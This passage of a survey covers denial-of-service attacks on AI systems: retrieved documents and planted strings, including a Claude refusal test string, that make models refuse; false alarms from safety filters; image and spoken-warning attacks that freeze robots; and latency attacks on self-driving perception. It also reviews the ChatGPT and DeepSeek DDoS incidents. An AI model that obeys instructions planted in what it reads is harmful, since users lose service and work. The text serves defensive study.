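| Mistral-7b | 36% | 28–45% |

The attack worked much less well on models it wasn't designed for. A blocker made for one small model never blocked more than 19% of questions on another, or more than 13% on eight larger models, including versions of GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Claude 3.5. An attacker would therefore need to experiment on the target system itself. When the team ran the search against commercial models, the attack blocked one question in ten on GPT-4o and three in ten on GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash. The average search took 160 rounds with 32 new versions in each, or about 5,000 edits and queries to block one question. Many services would limit or notice that much activity.

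Shafran and colleagues also argue that models with better safety scores are easier to block, because the attack exploits their reluctance to give harmful answers. In the main comparison, Llama-2-7b had the best toxicity score and was the most vulnerable. This is weak evidence of a general pattern, because the comparison includes only three models and the benchmark scored a different version of Mistral from the one they attacked.

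A filter for unnatural text separated the optimised blockers almost perfectly from ordinary documents, but it would miss a document containing a plain-language order to refuse. Such orders needed no optimisation and blocked up to 90% of questions. In a test with 20 questions, SecAlign, a training method that teaches models to ignore instructions in retrieved text, reduced the success rate of plain orders to at most 10% and that of optimised blockers to at most 20%. A similar method, StruQ, made the optimised blockers more effective in eight of nine tests.

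Rephrasing the user's question before retrieval reduced the share of blocked questions to between 2% and 16%. The researchers warn that rephrasing can harm ordinary use, because about 10% of questions no longer got an answer. But about 9% got an answer only after rephrasing, so the net loss was small. The main drawbacks are an extra model call for each question and occasional changes to the question's meaning.

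Researchers disagree about how noticeable refusals are. Shafran and colleagues consider them stealthy because models often refuse even without an attack and users can't fact-check a refusal. Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, in *Beyond Explicit Refusals*, call them conspicuous and propose an attack that produces fluent answers with no useful information. A user may well not notice a single refusal, but an operator can count refusals across the whole service. Empty answers are harder to count because a person or another model has to judge the content of each one.

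### A test command that anyone could use

A feature of Anthropic's Claude allowed a similar attack without any search. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* gave developers a string for testing what their applications do when Claude refuses to continue. The string also worked in text the developer had not written. According to *Blocking Claude*, the model ended conversations after reading files or web pages that contained it. Nick Frichette, who analysed the problem, lists support tickets, tool results and shared chats among the other places an attacker could put it.

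Because applications usually resend the whole conversation, one encounter with the string could block every later request. The user then had to remove the string or start again, and could lose the work in the conversation. The mistake was to accept a control command from any text the model read, without checking who had sent it. *[Deprecated] Break LLM Workflows with Claude's Refusal Magic String* describes the behaviour as now patched.

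### False alarms from safety filters

An attacker can also make a service's safety filter reject another user's harmless requests. Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2024), in *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword*, considered an attacker who does this by inserting a short text into the template that the victim's software adds to every request. The text could get there through a software flaw or a malicious template that the victim downloads. The attacker may know the filter's parameters or may only be able to send queries and read the replies.

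The table shows the share of harmless requests that each safeguard rejected, broken down by where the attacker's text appeared. Llama Guard 3 is an open filter from Meta, while the GPT models refuse unsafe requests themselves.

| Safeguard and attacker's access | End | Beginning | Random position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, parameters known | 98.8% | 94.4% | 83.5% |
| Llama Guard 3, queries only | 85.1% | 86.6% | 51.3% |
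| GPT-3.5, queries only | 52.7% | 28.7% | 15.5% |
| GPT-4o, queries only | 15.5% | 12.7% | 12.0% |

Meta's Llama Guard became more vulnerable between its first and third versions. When the attacker knew the model's parameters, the average rejection rate across seven settings rose from 76% to 93%. Texts optimised against Llama Guard 3 blocked only 0.7% of requests when used on GPT-4o. Zhang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o resisted better because of its reasoning ability, but they did not test this.

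In another version of the threat, the attacker supplies harmful examples for fine-tuning. This made GPT-3.5 reject 57% of harmless requests, or 78% when the attacker could also insert a trigger into those requests. GPT-4o rejected 2% and 13%, respectively.

Zhang and colleagues tested two defences that make the filter less sensitive to hostile text. These reduced the attack's success, but even without an attack, the filter caught fewer than 30% of unsafe requests and rejected more than 10% of safe ones. The attacker must be able to rewrite the victim's templates, and someone with that much access could also disable the software outright. The main advantage of causing false alarms is therefore that the victim may blame the provider.

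### Robots that freeze or obey false warnings

Some robots use vision-language-action models, which turn a camera picture and a written instruction into movements. These models have a token that ends a sequence of actions or tells the robot to do nothing. *FreezeVLA* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that alters pictures to make the model choose this token immediately. Attacks meant to lengthen chatbot answers do the reverse, trying to make the end-of-sequence token less likely.

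The attack froze OpenVLA in 95.4% of cases, SpatialVLA in 73.3% and π0 in 59.8%, an average of 76.2%. It changed each pixel value by at most 4 levels out of 255. Random changes of the same size froze OpenVLA 8.3% of the time and had no effect on the other two models. The attacker needs full access to the model's parameters but doesn't need to know the user's instruction, because the attack tunes each image against 20 different instructions. Most of the improvement over older methods came from using many instructions. A simpler attack that also used many instructions averaged 70.1% on SpatialVLA, and searching for especially resistant wording added only about 3 percentage points.

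A frozen robot may also stay frozen because its camera keeps capturing the same scene. If an attack instead makes the robot move incorrectly, the camera may move too and spoil the effect of the altered picture. Wang and colleagues add that people could mistake a frozen robot for one that is on standby or has finished its task.

In *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-controlled robots*, Steinberg and Gal (2026) used ordinary safety warnings instead of altered pictures. In their scenario, a loudspeaker hidden near a robot plays a short warning, which a speech recogniser turns into text for the language model controlling the robot. The model stops the robot, as it should for a real warning.

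The attack succeeded more often when the model received different warnings than when it received the same one repeatedly. These are the shares of trials in which four models chose a complete stop, using the six most effective phrases:

| Warnings received | Gemini 3 Flash | InternVL3.5 | Qwen3-VL | GPT-5 Nano |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 74.2% | 38.3% | 70.0% | 64.6% |
| The same one three times | 80.0% | 29.2% | 43.3% | 59.4% |
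| Three different ones | 98.3% | 79.2% | 90.0% | 95.6% |

The 98.3% figure therefore applies to one model given three different warnings. The paper's introduction attributes it to conversations over several turns, but in that test the highest rate of complete stops was 87%. Steinberg and Gal suggest that the models treat different warnings as independent evidence of an emergency. That would be sensible with real sensors, but here one attacker produced all the warnings. Claims were less effective when the camera could check them. Across all the defences tested, a report of an overheating motor stopped the robot 10.9% of the time, compared with 2.4% for a report of a spill on the floor.

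Safety training does not seem to explain the result. The pair also tested a version of Qwen3-VL with its safety training removed, and it stopped in 14.5% of trials, compared with 13.8% for the original. A model that follows instructions may stop simply because its input contains an instruction to stop.

Neither study used a physical robot. Wang and colleagues tested their altered pictures on simulation benchmarks. Steinberg and Gal used computer-generated household scenes and put the warnings directly into the transcript, so they did not test whether a real microphone and speech recogniser would pick up the warnings. Both studies show how models choose actions, but they are weaker evidence of what would happen in a home or factory.

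### Why a cautious system is easy to disable

Stopping when in doubt protects people from a robot's mistakes, but it also lets anyone who can create doubt stop the robot. Suppose the robot cannot tell genuine warnings from false ones and stops with probability q after either. If there are g genuine and f false warnings in a month, its expected loss is:

loss = (1 − q) × g × H + q × f × S

Suppose a robot receives g genuine warnings and f false ones. Ignoring a genuine warning causes harm H, and stopping unnecessarily causes harm S. The robot should always stop when warned if g × H is larger than f × S, and never stop if it is smaller. Stopping half the time is never better than both of these policies. If H is 1,000 times S, the robot should obey every warning until the false ones outnumber the genuine ones by 1,000 to one.

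With one genuine warning a month, an attacker would pass that point with about 33 false warnings a day. The owner would then lose less if the robot ignored all warnings, including the real one, though he would probably try to find the loudspeaker before resorting to that. To do better, the robot needs information that separates true warnings from false ones, such as a motor-temperature reading or proof of who is speaking.

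This calculation also holds only if stopping is safe. It usually is for a robot sorting packages, but a surgical robot may cause harm by stopping halfway through a procedure. A car may cause a collision by halting suddenly in traffic, just as it may by recognising an obstacle too late. According to Gu and colleagues, whether an attack on a model becomes a failure of the whole system depends partly on the fallback policy.

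### Safer ways to stop

Steinberg and Gal tried to reduce false stops by changing the model's standing instructions. The table shows the average results for four models under the five most effective phrases. "Any disruption" also includes false alerts to people and pauses to acknowledge a warning.

| Instruction | Complete stops | Any disruption |
|---|---|---|
| Trust spoken warnings | 68% | 72% |
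| Accept only registered voices | 58% | 70% |
| Require visual confirmation | 31% | 50% |
| Become cautious instead of stopping | 24% | 53% |
| Check the warning in four steps | 22% | 42% |
| Treat all audio as unreliable | 12% | 41% |
| Require several signals within five seconds | 9% | 41% |

They conclude that these defences change the form of the disruption without removing it. That is mainly true of Qwen3-VL, which often paused even without an attack. For the other three models, an instruction to treat audio as unreliable reduced disruption from an average of 64% to 22%. More seriously, all four models responded to fewer than 7% of genuine hazards when given this instruction.

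Partial service helped somewhat, as disruption on those three models fell to 37% when the instruction was to become cautious instead of stopping. A document system could also offer partial service by showing the user the documents it found when it declines to answer. The user could then read the ordinary documents and perhaps notice the strange one.

A robot can also ask a person to check a warning, but each false alarm takes someone's time. Steinberg and Gal warn that staff may learn to ignore the alerts, though they did not test this on people. For safety filters, Zhang and colleagues recommend that users who see many failed requests inspect the whole path from their software to the model. This could uncover a tampered template, but only after the attack has blocked work.

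Authentication works only if the system checks identity before the text reaches the model. Telling the model to accept only registered voices did little because a transcript contains no voice to verify. Labelling the operator's speech as verified and the attacker's as unknown reduced complete stops on InternVL3.5 from 11.8% to 4.9% across all phrases and defences, but slightly increased them on Gemini and Qwen3-VL. Giving the operator a separate text channel worked better, with complete-stop rates of 2.2% to 3.9% on the four models.

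Steinberg and Gal recommend verifying voices in the speech recogniser and using safety devices that operate independently of the language model, but they tested neither. Strict authentication would also block a visitor who sees a child in the robot's path and shouts for it to stop. A physical emergency button would let that visitor stop the robot without letting a distant attacker do the same, if the button is within reach.

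## Slowing the camera system of a self-driving car

A self-driving car has to interpret each camera image soon enough to act on it. *TrackShield* (Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues, 2026) gives a typical limit of 33 to 100 milliseconds per image. If the system takes a second to process an image, a car travelling at 50 km/h covers about 14 metres before it can react to it. Unlike the frozen robots described above, which stop moving, a car whose camera system falls behind may keep driving on out-of-date information.

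### How the system finds and follows objects

Most camera systems work in three stages. First, a neural network called the detector draws boxes around possible objects and gives each box a confidence score. It often draws several boxes around the same car or pedestrian, so in the second stage a filter called non-maximum suppression (NMS) removes the duplicates. NMS keeps the box with the highest score, deletes any others that overlap it by more than a set amount, and then repeats this with the highest-scoring box that remains.

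The third stage, the tracker, follows objects from one picture to the next. For each known object, it keeps a track, which is a record of where the object is and how it is moving. The tracker predicts where each object should be in the new picture and compares that with the new boxes. It updates a track when a box matches the prediction, and it may start a new track for a box that matches nothing.

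The detector's neural network does the same amount of arithmetic for every picture, but the filter and the tracker have more to do when there are more boxes. The filter normally deletes most boxes after a few comparisons. If none of the boxes overlap, it can't delete any and has to compare every pair:

comparisons = n(n − 1) ÷ 2

Comparing every pair of boxes takes 4,950 comparisons for 100 boxes and 499,500 for 1,000. The tracker's work grows roughly in proportion to the number of boxes multiplied by the number of tracks.

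Early attacks on these systems, such as *Overload* (2023) and Phantom Sponges, targeted the filter. They altered the picture so that the detector reported many false objects that did not overlap. But many systems cap how many boxes a picture can pass to the tracker, so flooding a single picture with false objects has a limited effect on the tracker.

### Why false tracks persist

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *SlowTrack*, found a way around this limit by spreading the attack over many pictures. A tracker doesn't delete a track as soon as it loses sight of the object, because a pedestrian who walks behind a van will probably reappear. It keeps the track for a set number of pictures, R. If each picture can pass on at most D boxes, the worst case is:

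tracks = R × D

comparisons per picture = R × D²

With R at 30 and D at 500, the tracker could accumulate 15,000 tracks and need 7.5 million comparisons per picture, even if no picture exceeds the limit of 500 boxes. In practice, attacks fall well short of this worst case. When Gu and colleagues ran SlowTrack with these settings, the number of tracks rose from about 20 to about 1,700.

SlowTrack makes groups of false objects appear in one part of the picture after another, so the tracker treats them as new. It also makes each group reappear before its tracks expire. A stricter confidence threshold helps only a little. In one test, raising it from 0.2 to 0.4 reduced the increase in tracks from about 92 times the normal number to about 68 times.

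Ma and colleagues tested the attack on four trackers, using two video collections and three GPUs. They report that it added an average of 453.8 times the normal processing time to tracking and 28.4 times to the whole camera system, so the whole system took 29.4 times as long as usual. The attacker had to know the detector's parameters and alter the video digitally.

### From a slow stage to a missed deadline

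The added time is 453.8 for tracking but only 28.4 for the whole system because tracking normally takes up a small part of the total time. By the formula given earlier, when a stage with a normal share f of the time takes A times as long, the whole system takes 1 + f(A − 1) times as long. Dividing 28.4 by 453.8 gives an f of about 6%. If the deadline is twice the normal time, the attack causes a miss only when f(A − 1) is greater than 1, which requires tracking to take about 17 times as long as usual. An attack that made tracking ten times slower would look severe if tracking were measured alone, but the car would still meet this deadline.

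The 6% is one average divided by another, and individual systems vary widely. The table uses Ma and colleagues' results for one video collection on an RTX 2080 Ti, a GPU that some test vehicles carry. The formula gives the last two columns.

| Tracker | Tracking slowdown | Whole-system slowdown | Time per picture under attack | Tracking's normal share | Tracking slowdown that doubles the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
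| SORT | 227 | 52 | 1.08 s | 23% | 5.4 |
| FairMOT | 281 | 39 | 1.73 s | 14% | 8.3 |
| ByteTrack | 170 | 10.5 | 0.62 s | 6% | 19 |
| BoT-SORT | 60 | 26 | 4.10 s | 43% | 3.3 |

BoT-SORT had by far the smallest tracking slowdown but the longest delay, because it is normally slow and spends much of its time on tracking. The shares are probably slight overestimates, because the formula counts all the added time as tracking time, but false objects can also slow the duplicate filter.

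### Crashes in a simulator

To find out whether such delays could cause a crash, Ma and colleagues ran Apollo, driving software from the Chinese company Baidu, in a simulator. They added delays modelled on their measurements to Apollo's camera system, rather than running the altered pictures through the software. In one scenario another vehicle changed lanes, and in the other the car approached a junction with a stop sign.

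The simulated car crashed in 95% of 80 runs with SlowTrack's delays and never crashed without an attack. The paper's introduction gives 70%, but its abstract and detailed results give 95%. Two earlier attacks, Phantom Sponges and Overload, caused crashes in 20% and 41% of runs, an average of about 30%.

These crash rates don't closely follow the delays that the team measured. When Overload was used against BoT-SORT, the camera system took about 3.2 seconds per picture and the car crashed in half the runs. When SlowTrack was used against ByteTrack, the system took only 0.6 seconds per picture, but the car crashed in 85% of runs. The simulation is reasonable evidence that a late camera system can cause a crash, but weak evidence of how much delay a car can tolerate.

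### Projectors and messages from other cars

Ma and colleagues wrote that they did not know whether SlowTrack would work in the physical world. An attacker on the street can't edit the camera's pictures, so they have to change what the camera sees. Two later projects did this with a projector, and the researchers on each claim theirs was the first physical latency attack on a driving system.

*SlowPerception* (2024) projected its patterns and filmed them from the viewpoint of a car driving, braking and turning. Camera systems that processed the video averaged 2.5 seconds per picture and held an average of 1,918 tracks. The delay was shorter than in the purely digital version of the attack.

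Muller, Song and colleagues, in *Investigating Physical Latency Attacks against Camera-based Perception*, tested an attack called DetStorm in 34 outdoor trials, 15 of them in daylight. DetStorm adapts its projected patterns to nearby surfaces such as roads, walls and parked cars as the scene changes. The attacker can hold the projector or mount it on a vehicle that follows the victim. The team ran the recorded video on five kinds of hardware:

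| Hardware | Normal time | Average under attack | Longest under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jetson Nano (small embedded computer) | 0.13 s | 7.17 s | 8.1 s |
| Jetson TX2 (small embedded computer) | 0.11 s | 3.2 s | 6.05 s |
| RTX 2080 Ti (fitted to the test car) | 0.06 s | 1.79 s | 3 s |
| RTX 3070 | 0.03 s | 0.18 s | 0.6 s |
| RTX 3080 | 0.01 s | 0.17 s | 0.56 s |

The 8.1 seconds in the paper's abstract therefore comes from a small embedded computer, while the longest delay on the test car's GPU was 3 seconds. The normal times come from a different video collection, so the table can't give an exact amplification factor.

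The attack never affected how the real test car drove. A person stayed in control throughout, and the team measured the delays by replaying the recordings while the car was parked. Collisions happened only in a simulation with Autoware, an open-source driving program, when the delay was 0.27 seconds or more. On the two fastest GPUs, the delay exceeded 0.27 seconds in the worst cases but not on average, so better hardware might prevent many of these collisions.

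A car may also receive hostile data by radio. In cooperative perception, nearby vehicles share their sensor data so that each can detect objects hidden from its own sensors. Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) attacked this process in *CP-FREEZER* using point clouds, the three-dimensional measurements that laser scanners produce. On a real vehicle testbed, the attack made processing more than 90 times slower and raised the time per frame above 3 seconds in every trial. These results don't show whether the delay would cause crashes on a road, and they apply only to cars that accept sensor data from others.

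### Do the attacks work on other systems?

In *Latency NMS Attacks*, Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2025) argue that published attacks on the duplicate filter have little practical effect. Monteuuis and Petit also helped develop two such attacks, DetStorm and CP-FREEZER. The three built an evaluation method called EVADE and used it to retest attacks accepted at leading conferences. According to Gu and colleagues' survey, they tested four attacks on 15 models and seven hardware platforms.

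Monteuuis and colleagues conclude that attacks on the filter are, in their current form, "just fantasy". The attacks did not produce the delays their inventors had claimed, and they transferred poorly to other models, even within the same family. The claimed delays appeared to be unachievable on GPUs, although the team inferred this from timings of the filter. The delays they found were short enough for the later stages of the system to tolerate. Three defences also worked against the attacks.

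EVADE examined attacks on the duplicate filter, not attacks that build up false tracks over many pictures, so it doesn't refute SlowTrack. But it gives good reason to doubt large slowdowns measured on only a few models and machines. Gu and colleagues' tests of SlowTrack's released code support that doubt. With ByteTrack on a Jetson AGX Orin, a more powerful embedded computer, tracking took 43 times as long and the whole system 4.5 times as long, whereas Ma and colleagues had measured factors of about 170 and 10 for the same tracker. The comparison is rough because the two teams used different hardware and somewhat different versions of the attack. On one of the seven video sequences Gu and colleagues tried, the attack added only 6% to the total time.

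Attacks on the filter may still matter on small computers. Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Can't Slow Me Down*, trained a detector to resist these attacks and tested it on one such computer, a Jetson Orin NX. Their defence raised the detector's speed under attack from 13 pictures a second, which is too slow for a camera that records 30, to 43.

### Detectors without a duplicate filter

Some newer detectors learn to draw only one box per object and don't need the filter. In *TrackFlood*, Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues (2026) tested whether this prevents latency attacks. They ran three such detectors, YOLOv10, YOLO26 and RT-DETR, with several trackers on a Jetson AGX Orin. The attack changed each detector's running time by no more than 1%, but the false objects still slowed the tracker.

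With the tracker ByteTrack, changing pixel values by at most 8 levels out of 255 made the whole system take 1.09 to 1.47 times as long, but it still processed every picture within the 33-millisecond deadline. In a stress test with changes of up to 32 levels, it took 1.9 to 6.9 times as long, and YOLOv10 missed the deadline on 62% of pictures. With another tracker, OC-SORT, YOLOv10 took 13.5 times as long and missed every deadline. Severe delays mostly required changes much larger than 8 levels.

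The experiments also show that an attack slows a tracker by a smaller factor when the tracker has a fixed amount of other work to do. BoT-SORT can estimate the camera's own movement before it matches objects, and this step takes about 12 to 21 milliseconds per picture regardless of how many objects there are. The same false objects made the tracker take 3.08 times as long without this step, but only 1.23 times as long with it.

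Despite the smaller factor, this version of BoT-SORT was the only tracker that missed deadlines with changes of 8 levels. It missed them on 9% to 85% of pictures, depending on the detector, because the extra step had already used up most of the available time. The system that missed 85% had also missed the deadline on 70% of pictures under a weaker attack that barely slowed it, so most of its misses were due to its own slowness rather than the attacker.

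### Keeping the tracker on time

TrackShield, Gu and colleagues' defence against SlowTrack, works inside the tracker. It always limits how many tracks and boxes can enter each step of the matching process. If it detects unusual growth in the number of tracks, it also limits how many new tracks can start. If the growth continues, it deletes tracks that are very new or poorly supported.

The team set a deadline of 50 milliseconds, because the system on their Jetson AGX Orin already took longer than 33 without an attack. These are the results for one video sequence:

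| Setting | Average number of tracks | Average tracking time | Time exceeded by the slowest 1% of pictures | Pictures over 50 ms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary video, no defence | 20.5 | 3.27 ms | 41.4 ms | 0% |
| Attack, no defence | 1,677.7 | 139.90 ms | 190.9 ms | 100% |
| Attack, matching limits only | 489.7 | 12.62 ms | 58.4 ms | 79.6% |
| Attack, full TrackShield | 1.8 | 6.27 ms | 48.8 ms | 0.7% |

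The full defence reduced tracking time under attack from 139.90 to 6.27 milliseconds. On ordinary video it added about one millisecond per picture.

These figures also allow a second check of the formula. They imply that the whole system normally takes about 40 milliseconds, with tracking taking 8% of that. Only about 10 milliseconds are left before the deadline, so an attack would break it by making tracking take about four times as long, or 13 milliseconds. This is much less than the factor of 17 in the earlier example, mainly because the deadline leaves less spare time. With the matching limits alone, tracking averaged slightly less than 13 milliseconds, but most pictures were still late. The false objects probably added 2 or 3 milliseconds in other stages, which the formula leaves out.

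TrackShield keeps the tracker fast during an attack, but the tracker still misses almost every real object. In a separate accuracy test, the defended tracker missed 12,047 of the 12,075 real objects marked in the video, compared with 8,263 without the defence. The defence removed nearly all of the 189,508 false objects that the undefended tracker reported, but while it detects a sustained attack, it deletes every new track, including those of real cars and pedestrians. In ordinary driving, it lowered a standard accuracy score only slightly, from 57.6 to 56.5.

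Gu and colleagues argue that poor output delivered on time still gives the car's other safety systems a chance to respond. This is plausible if those systems can detect that the tracker has lost nearly every object. A system that accepted the almost empty output as correct would treat the road as clear. They did not test how a complete car would respond.

TrackShield also leaves work outside the matching process exposed. Some trackers run an extra network on every box to recognise objects by their appearance, before TrackShield's limits apply. On one such tracker under attack, TrackShield reduced the time per picture from 26.65 seconds to 10.94, of which the appearance network took about 10.85. Limiting the number of boxes that leave the detector would protect that network. Gu and colleagues tested such a limit with RT-DETR. A cap of ten boxes almost eliminated the modest slowdown, but it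 let through only 42% of the boxes on ordinary pictures.

The team also did not test attackers who adapt to TrackShield. Such attackers could not push more work through the matching steps than the limits allow, but they might still add tracks too slowly to trigger the monitor, or attack the stages that the limits don't cover.

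## Traffic floods against ChatGPT and DeepSeek

OpenAI blamed outages in November 2023 on hostile traffic, and the Chinese company DeepSeek did the same in January 2025. Both companies had just released popular products, so real users may have caused part of the overload.

### ChatGPT in November 2023

SecurityWeek's *Major ChatGPT Outage Caused by DDoS Attack* dates the first partial outages to 7 November and the major one to 8 November. OpenAI had just presented new features to developers. According to The Decoder's *DDoS attack hits ChatGPT and OpenAI's API* (2023), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said use of the features was "far exceeding" expectations and warned of more instability.

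OpenAI's incident log, *Periodic outages across ChatGPT and API* (2023), begins at 12:03 Pacific time on 8 November. Engineers applied a fix within 38 minutes, but the outages continued. At 19:49 the company attributed them to "an abnormal traffic pattern reflective of a DDoS attack", and it closed the incident the next day, about 25 hours after the first notice. OpenAI didn't name an attacker or give the volume of traffic in the log. Its engineers had previously mistaken the rush of real users at ChatGPT's launch for an attack, according to The Stack.

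A group called Anonymous Sudan claimed responsibility on the messaging service Telegram. According to FBI agent Elliott Peterson's *Affidavit*, the group threatened further attacks unless OpenAI changed its chatbot's behaviour and fired its head of research. The group had demanded money from other victims, including $1 million from Microsoft that June.

The group's claims are weak evidence by themselves. It often supported them with reports from Check Host, a public tool that shows whether a website is responding but not why. In March 2024 the group posted a screenshot of a Facebook outage, but Peterson learned from a third party that internal problems had caused it.

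The US Department of Justice later produced stronger evidence. Its *Indictment* (2024) charges two Sudanese men and alleges that members of the group attacked OpenAI from their own server on 7 and 8 November, the two days the service failed. Peterson also obtained the attack tool's records and matched many of the group's public claims to them, though not necessarily the claim about OpenAI. These allegations are unproven, and they don't establish how much of the outage the attack caused.

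The group also rented out its tool. Axios' *Feds unmask duo running one of the most prolific hacker gangs* (2024) reports more than 100 users, and Peterson counted over 35,000 attacks in about a year. The indictment lists a January 2024 attack on the programming interface of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, but does not describe a resulting outage.

### DeepSeek in January 2025

DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 on 20 January. DeepSeek (2025) first reported the main disruption on its status page at 21:33 Chinese time on 27 January. Less than three hours later, it reported "large-scale malicious attacks" and limited new registrations, but existing users could still log in. According to Global Times' *DeepSeek faces surging cyberattacks, US IPs among thousands targeting Chinese AI start-up* (2025), people with Chinese phone numbers could still register. DeepSeek didn't say who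 was attacking or how, and it didn't answer The Record's questions about the source of the attacks (*OpenAI rival DeepSeek limits registration after 'large-scale malicious attacks'*).

Two Chinese security companies, NSFOCUS and XLab, published measurements. NSFOCUS's *The Undercurrent Behind the Rise of DeepSeek* (2025) describes reflection floods, in which an attacker sends small requests to badly configured servers and forges the victim's address as the return address, so the servers send much larger replies to the victim. XLab told Global Times that it also saw reflection floods, followed by a surge of web requests that imitated ordinary users. The attackers sent these requests through proxies, computers that pass on other people's traffic.

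On 30 January XLab also saw two botnets, which are networks of infected devices controlled by an attacker. Global Times' *Cyberattacks against DeepSeek escalate with botnets joining, command surging over 100 times* (2025) identifies them as HailBot and RapperBot. The table combines these accounts and uses Chinese time throughout.

| Date and time | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 20 January, 23:21 | Reflection flood on the chat service | NSFOCUS |
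| 25 January, 11:18 and 15:33 | Reflection floods on the chat service, then on the programming interface | NSFOCUS |
| 26 January, 13:12 | Reflection flood on the programming interface | NSFOCUS |
| 27 January, 18:09 | Reflection flood on the programming interface | NSFOCUS |
| 27 January, 21:33 | Company begins investigating poor performance | DeepSeek |
| 28 January, 00:19 | Company announces attacks and limits registrations | DeepSeek |
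| 28 January, 03:00–04:00 | Attacks peak, mostly proxied web requests | Global Times |
| 28 January, 13:12 and 15:01 | Reflection floods on the service's new addresses | NSFOCUS |
| 30 January, 01:00 and 02:00 | Two waves of botnet attacks | Global Times |
| 30 January, 23:59 | Company begins another investigation | DeepSeek |
| 8 February, 14:49 | Company closes the incident | DeepSeek |

These attacks don't closely match the timing of the disruption. The reflection floods that hit the programming interface before the announcement lasted 35 minutes on average, so the one on the evening of 27 January had probably ended well before the company's first notice. The peak that XLab measured came almost three hours after DeepSeek had announced the attacks. XLab had seen suspected proxied requests since early January, but they became the main method of attack only on 27 January. The surge in these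 requests fits the start of the disruption better, though XLab didn't report its volume or an hourly count.

The hundredfold escalation in the Global Times headline refers to commands sent to the botnets, so it doesn't show that traffic grew a hundredfold. XLab's reports differ on the date of RapperBot's attack on DeepSeek. *Botnets Never Die* places it in February and says the botnet had more than 50,000 infected devices.

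### Who attacked DeepSeek

NSFOCUS traced 20% of the attack infrastructure to the United States, 17% to Britain and 9% to Australia. In a reflection flood, the traffic reaches the victim from misused servers, so these percentages are weak evidence of where the attackers were. The floods quickly followed DeepSeek to its new internet addresses, which NSFOCUS saw as a sign of a professional team. But a public service has to publish its address so that customers can find it, and attackers can look it up just as easily.

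Both botnets accept paid orders, so identifying their operators would not identify the customer. In August 2025 American prosecutors charged Ethan Foltz, a 22-year-old from Oregon, with running RapperBot (US Department of Justice, *Oregon man charged with administering "Rapper Bot" DDoS-for-hire Botnet*). According to Krebs on Security (2025), the government says the botnet's most frequent customers took part in extorting online businesses, including gambling operations in China. RapperBot also reportedly carried out an attack that interrupted the social network X in March 2025. This evidence does not show who paid for the attack on DeepSeek or why.

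### How much popularity could explain

Ilia Kolochenko, head of the security company ImmuniWeb, told SC Media UK that DeepSeek might have been unable to handle its legitimate traffic and then presented the failure as an attack. The measurements by NSFOCUS and XLab make it unlikely that DeepSeek invented the attack, but they don't rule out that it was also short of capacity. The researchers cited earlier on resource-consumption threats attributed the disruptions around R1's launch to such a shortage.

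DeepSeek's service also failed when the company reported no attack. IsDown's *Outage in DeepSeek* (2025), a copy of DeepSeek's notices, records a 41-minute outage on 26 January with no stated cause. NSFOCUS detected a flood that day, so an attack may have contributed. IsDown also records an 18-day incident that began on 8 February, during which DeepSeek wrote that it was "working hard to optimize the system". That sounds more like a capacity problem than an attack.

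Limiting registrations also doesn't settle whether the traffic came from attackers or real users, because it would both stop attackers from opening new accounts and reduce the load from real newcomers. The timing doesn't help much either, because demand rises after a launch and attackers may choose the same moment for publicity.

Later figures show how often AI services fail without any reported attack. *Ookla*, IEEE ComSoc's summary of a report by the network-testing company Ookla, counts days when user complaints exceeded ten times a service's median. Four major AI services had six such days in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the first quarter of 2026. Anthropic's Claude accounted for 39 of the 51, which the report attributes to rapid adoption and scaling. An outage just after a popular launch is therefore weak evidence of an attack unless someone also measured hostile traffic.

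Attack traffic was present in both cases, but how much of the disruption it caused is unknown. Estimating this would require the providers to publish how many requests came from real users and from attackers, and how much capacity each group used.

### What network filters can stop

Filters work best against traffic that the service never needs. The servers misused in the reflection floods on DeepSeek included ones that tell computers the time. A chatbot doesn't need large numbers of replies from other organisations' time servers at its public address, so a filter can discard them by type. The filter has to be in a network that can carry the whole flood, because otherwise the traffic will block the victim's connection before it reaches the filter.

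Proxied web requests are harder to stop. Each one completes a normal connection and looks like a customer's request for a page or an answer, and the requests come from many addresses. Blocking a busy address may also cut off legitimate users who share it. Anonymous Sudan's tool also used proxies. Amazon employees who examined the group's attacks told Peterson that the traffic came from devices set up to forward requests automatically, rather than from infected machines.

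A network filter checks a request before the model starts writing, so a well-formed request for a very long answer can get past it, even from a single address. Suppose a service receives 1,000 requests a second, each 2 kilobytes long and leading to a 4,000-token answer. The model would have to write 4 million tokens a second, but the requests would total only 16 megabits a second, which many home connections could carry. Krebs on Security reports that some of RapperBot's biggest attacks exceeded 6 terabits a second, or 375,000 times as much. A filter that looks for unusual volumes of data would catch the botnet's traffic but could miss the long-answer requests. Stopping those would require limits inside the service, such as a cap on how much work each account can request.

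Filters can also cause outages. According to OpenAI (2026), faulty network maintenance at an infrastructure supplier disrupted ChatGPT and other services on 23 July 2026. After the services began to recover, the supplier's automatic flood protection disrupted them again. Full recovery took about three more hours.

### Dyn and the danger of a shared supplier

An attacker can also make an AI service unreachable by flooding a company it depends on. The best-known precedent is the attack of 21 October 2016 on Dyn, which ran part of the domain name system (DNS) for many websites. DNS converts a website's name into the numerical address of its server. When Dyn's DNS servers stopped responding, users in Europe and America lost access to many services whose own servers could still work.

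The attackers used Mirai, a program that infects internet-connected devices such as cameras. Its source code had leaked three weeks earlier, and other criminals have built new botnets from it since. Xiao Xinguang, chairman of the Chinese security company Antiy, told Huanqiu that HailBot and RapperBot both derive from Mirai.

A DNS failure spreads gradually because computers store each address for a set time after looking it up. If addresses stay valid for five minutes and the stored copies expire at an even rate, half the computers will need a new lookup after two and a half minutes, and all of them after five. Storing addresses for a day would let most users keep connecting during a short attack on DNS. But if a company needed to move its service to a new address, as DeepSeek did, some users would keep trying the old one for up to a day. Using a second DNS supplier avoids this tradeoff if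 the two don't depend on the same equipment.

Companies that filter traffic for many customers could be a similar point of failure. The indictment of Anonymous Sudan's alleged members says that they attacked Cloudflare on 9 November 2023, the day after ChatGPT's major outage. The group boasted that it had taken Cloudflare offline, but the indictment describes no failures at the services Cloudflare protects.

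### Why these cases don't confirm the laboratory attacks

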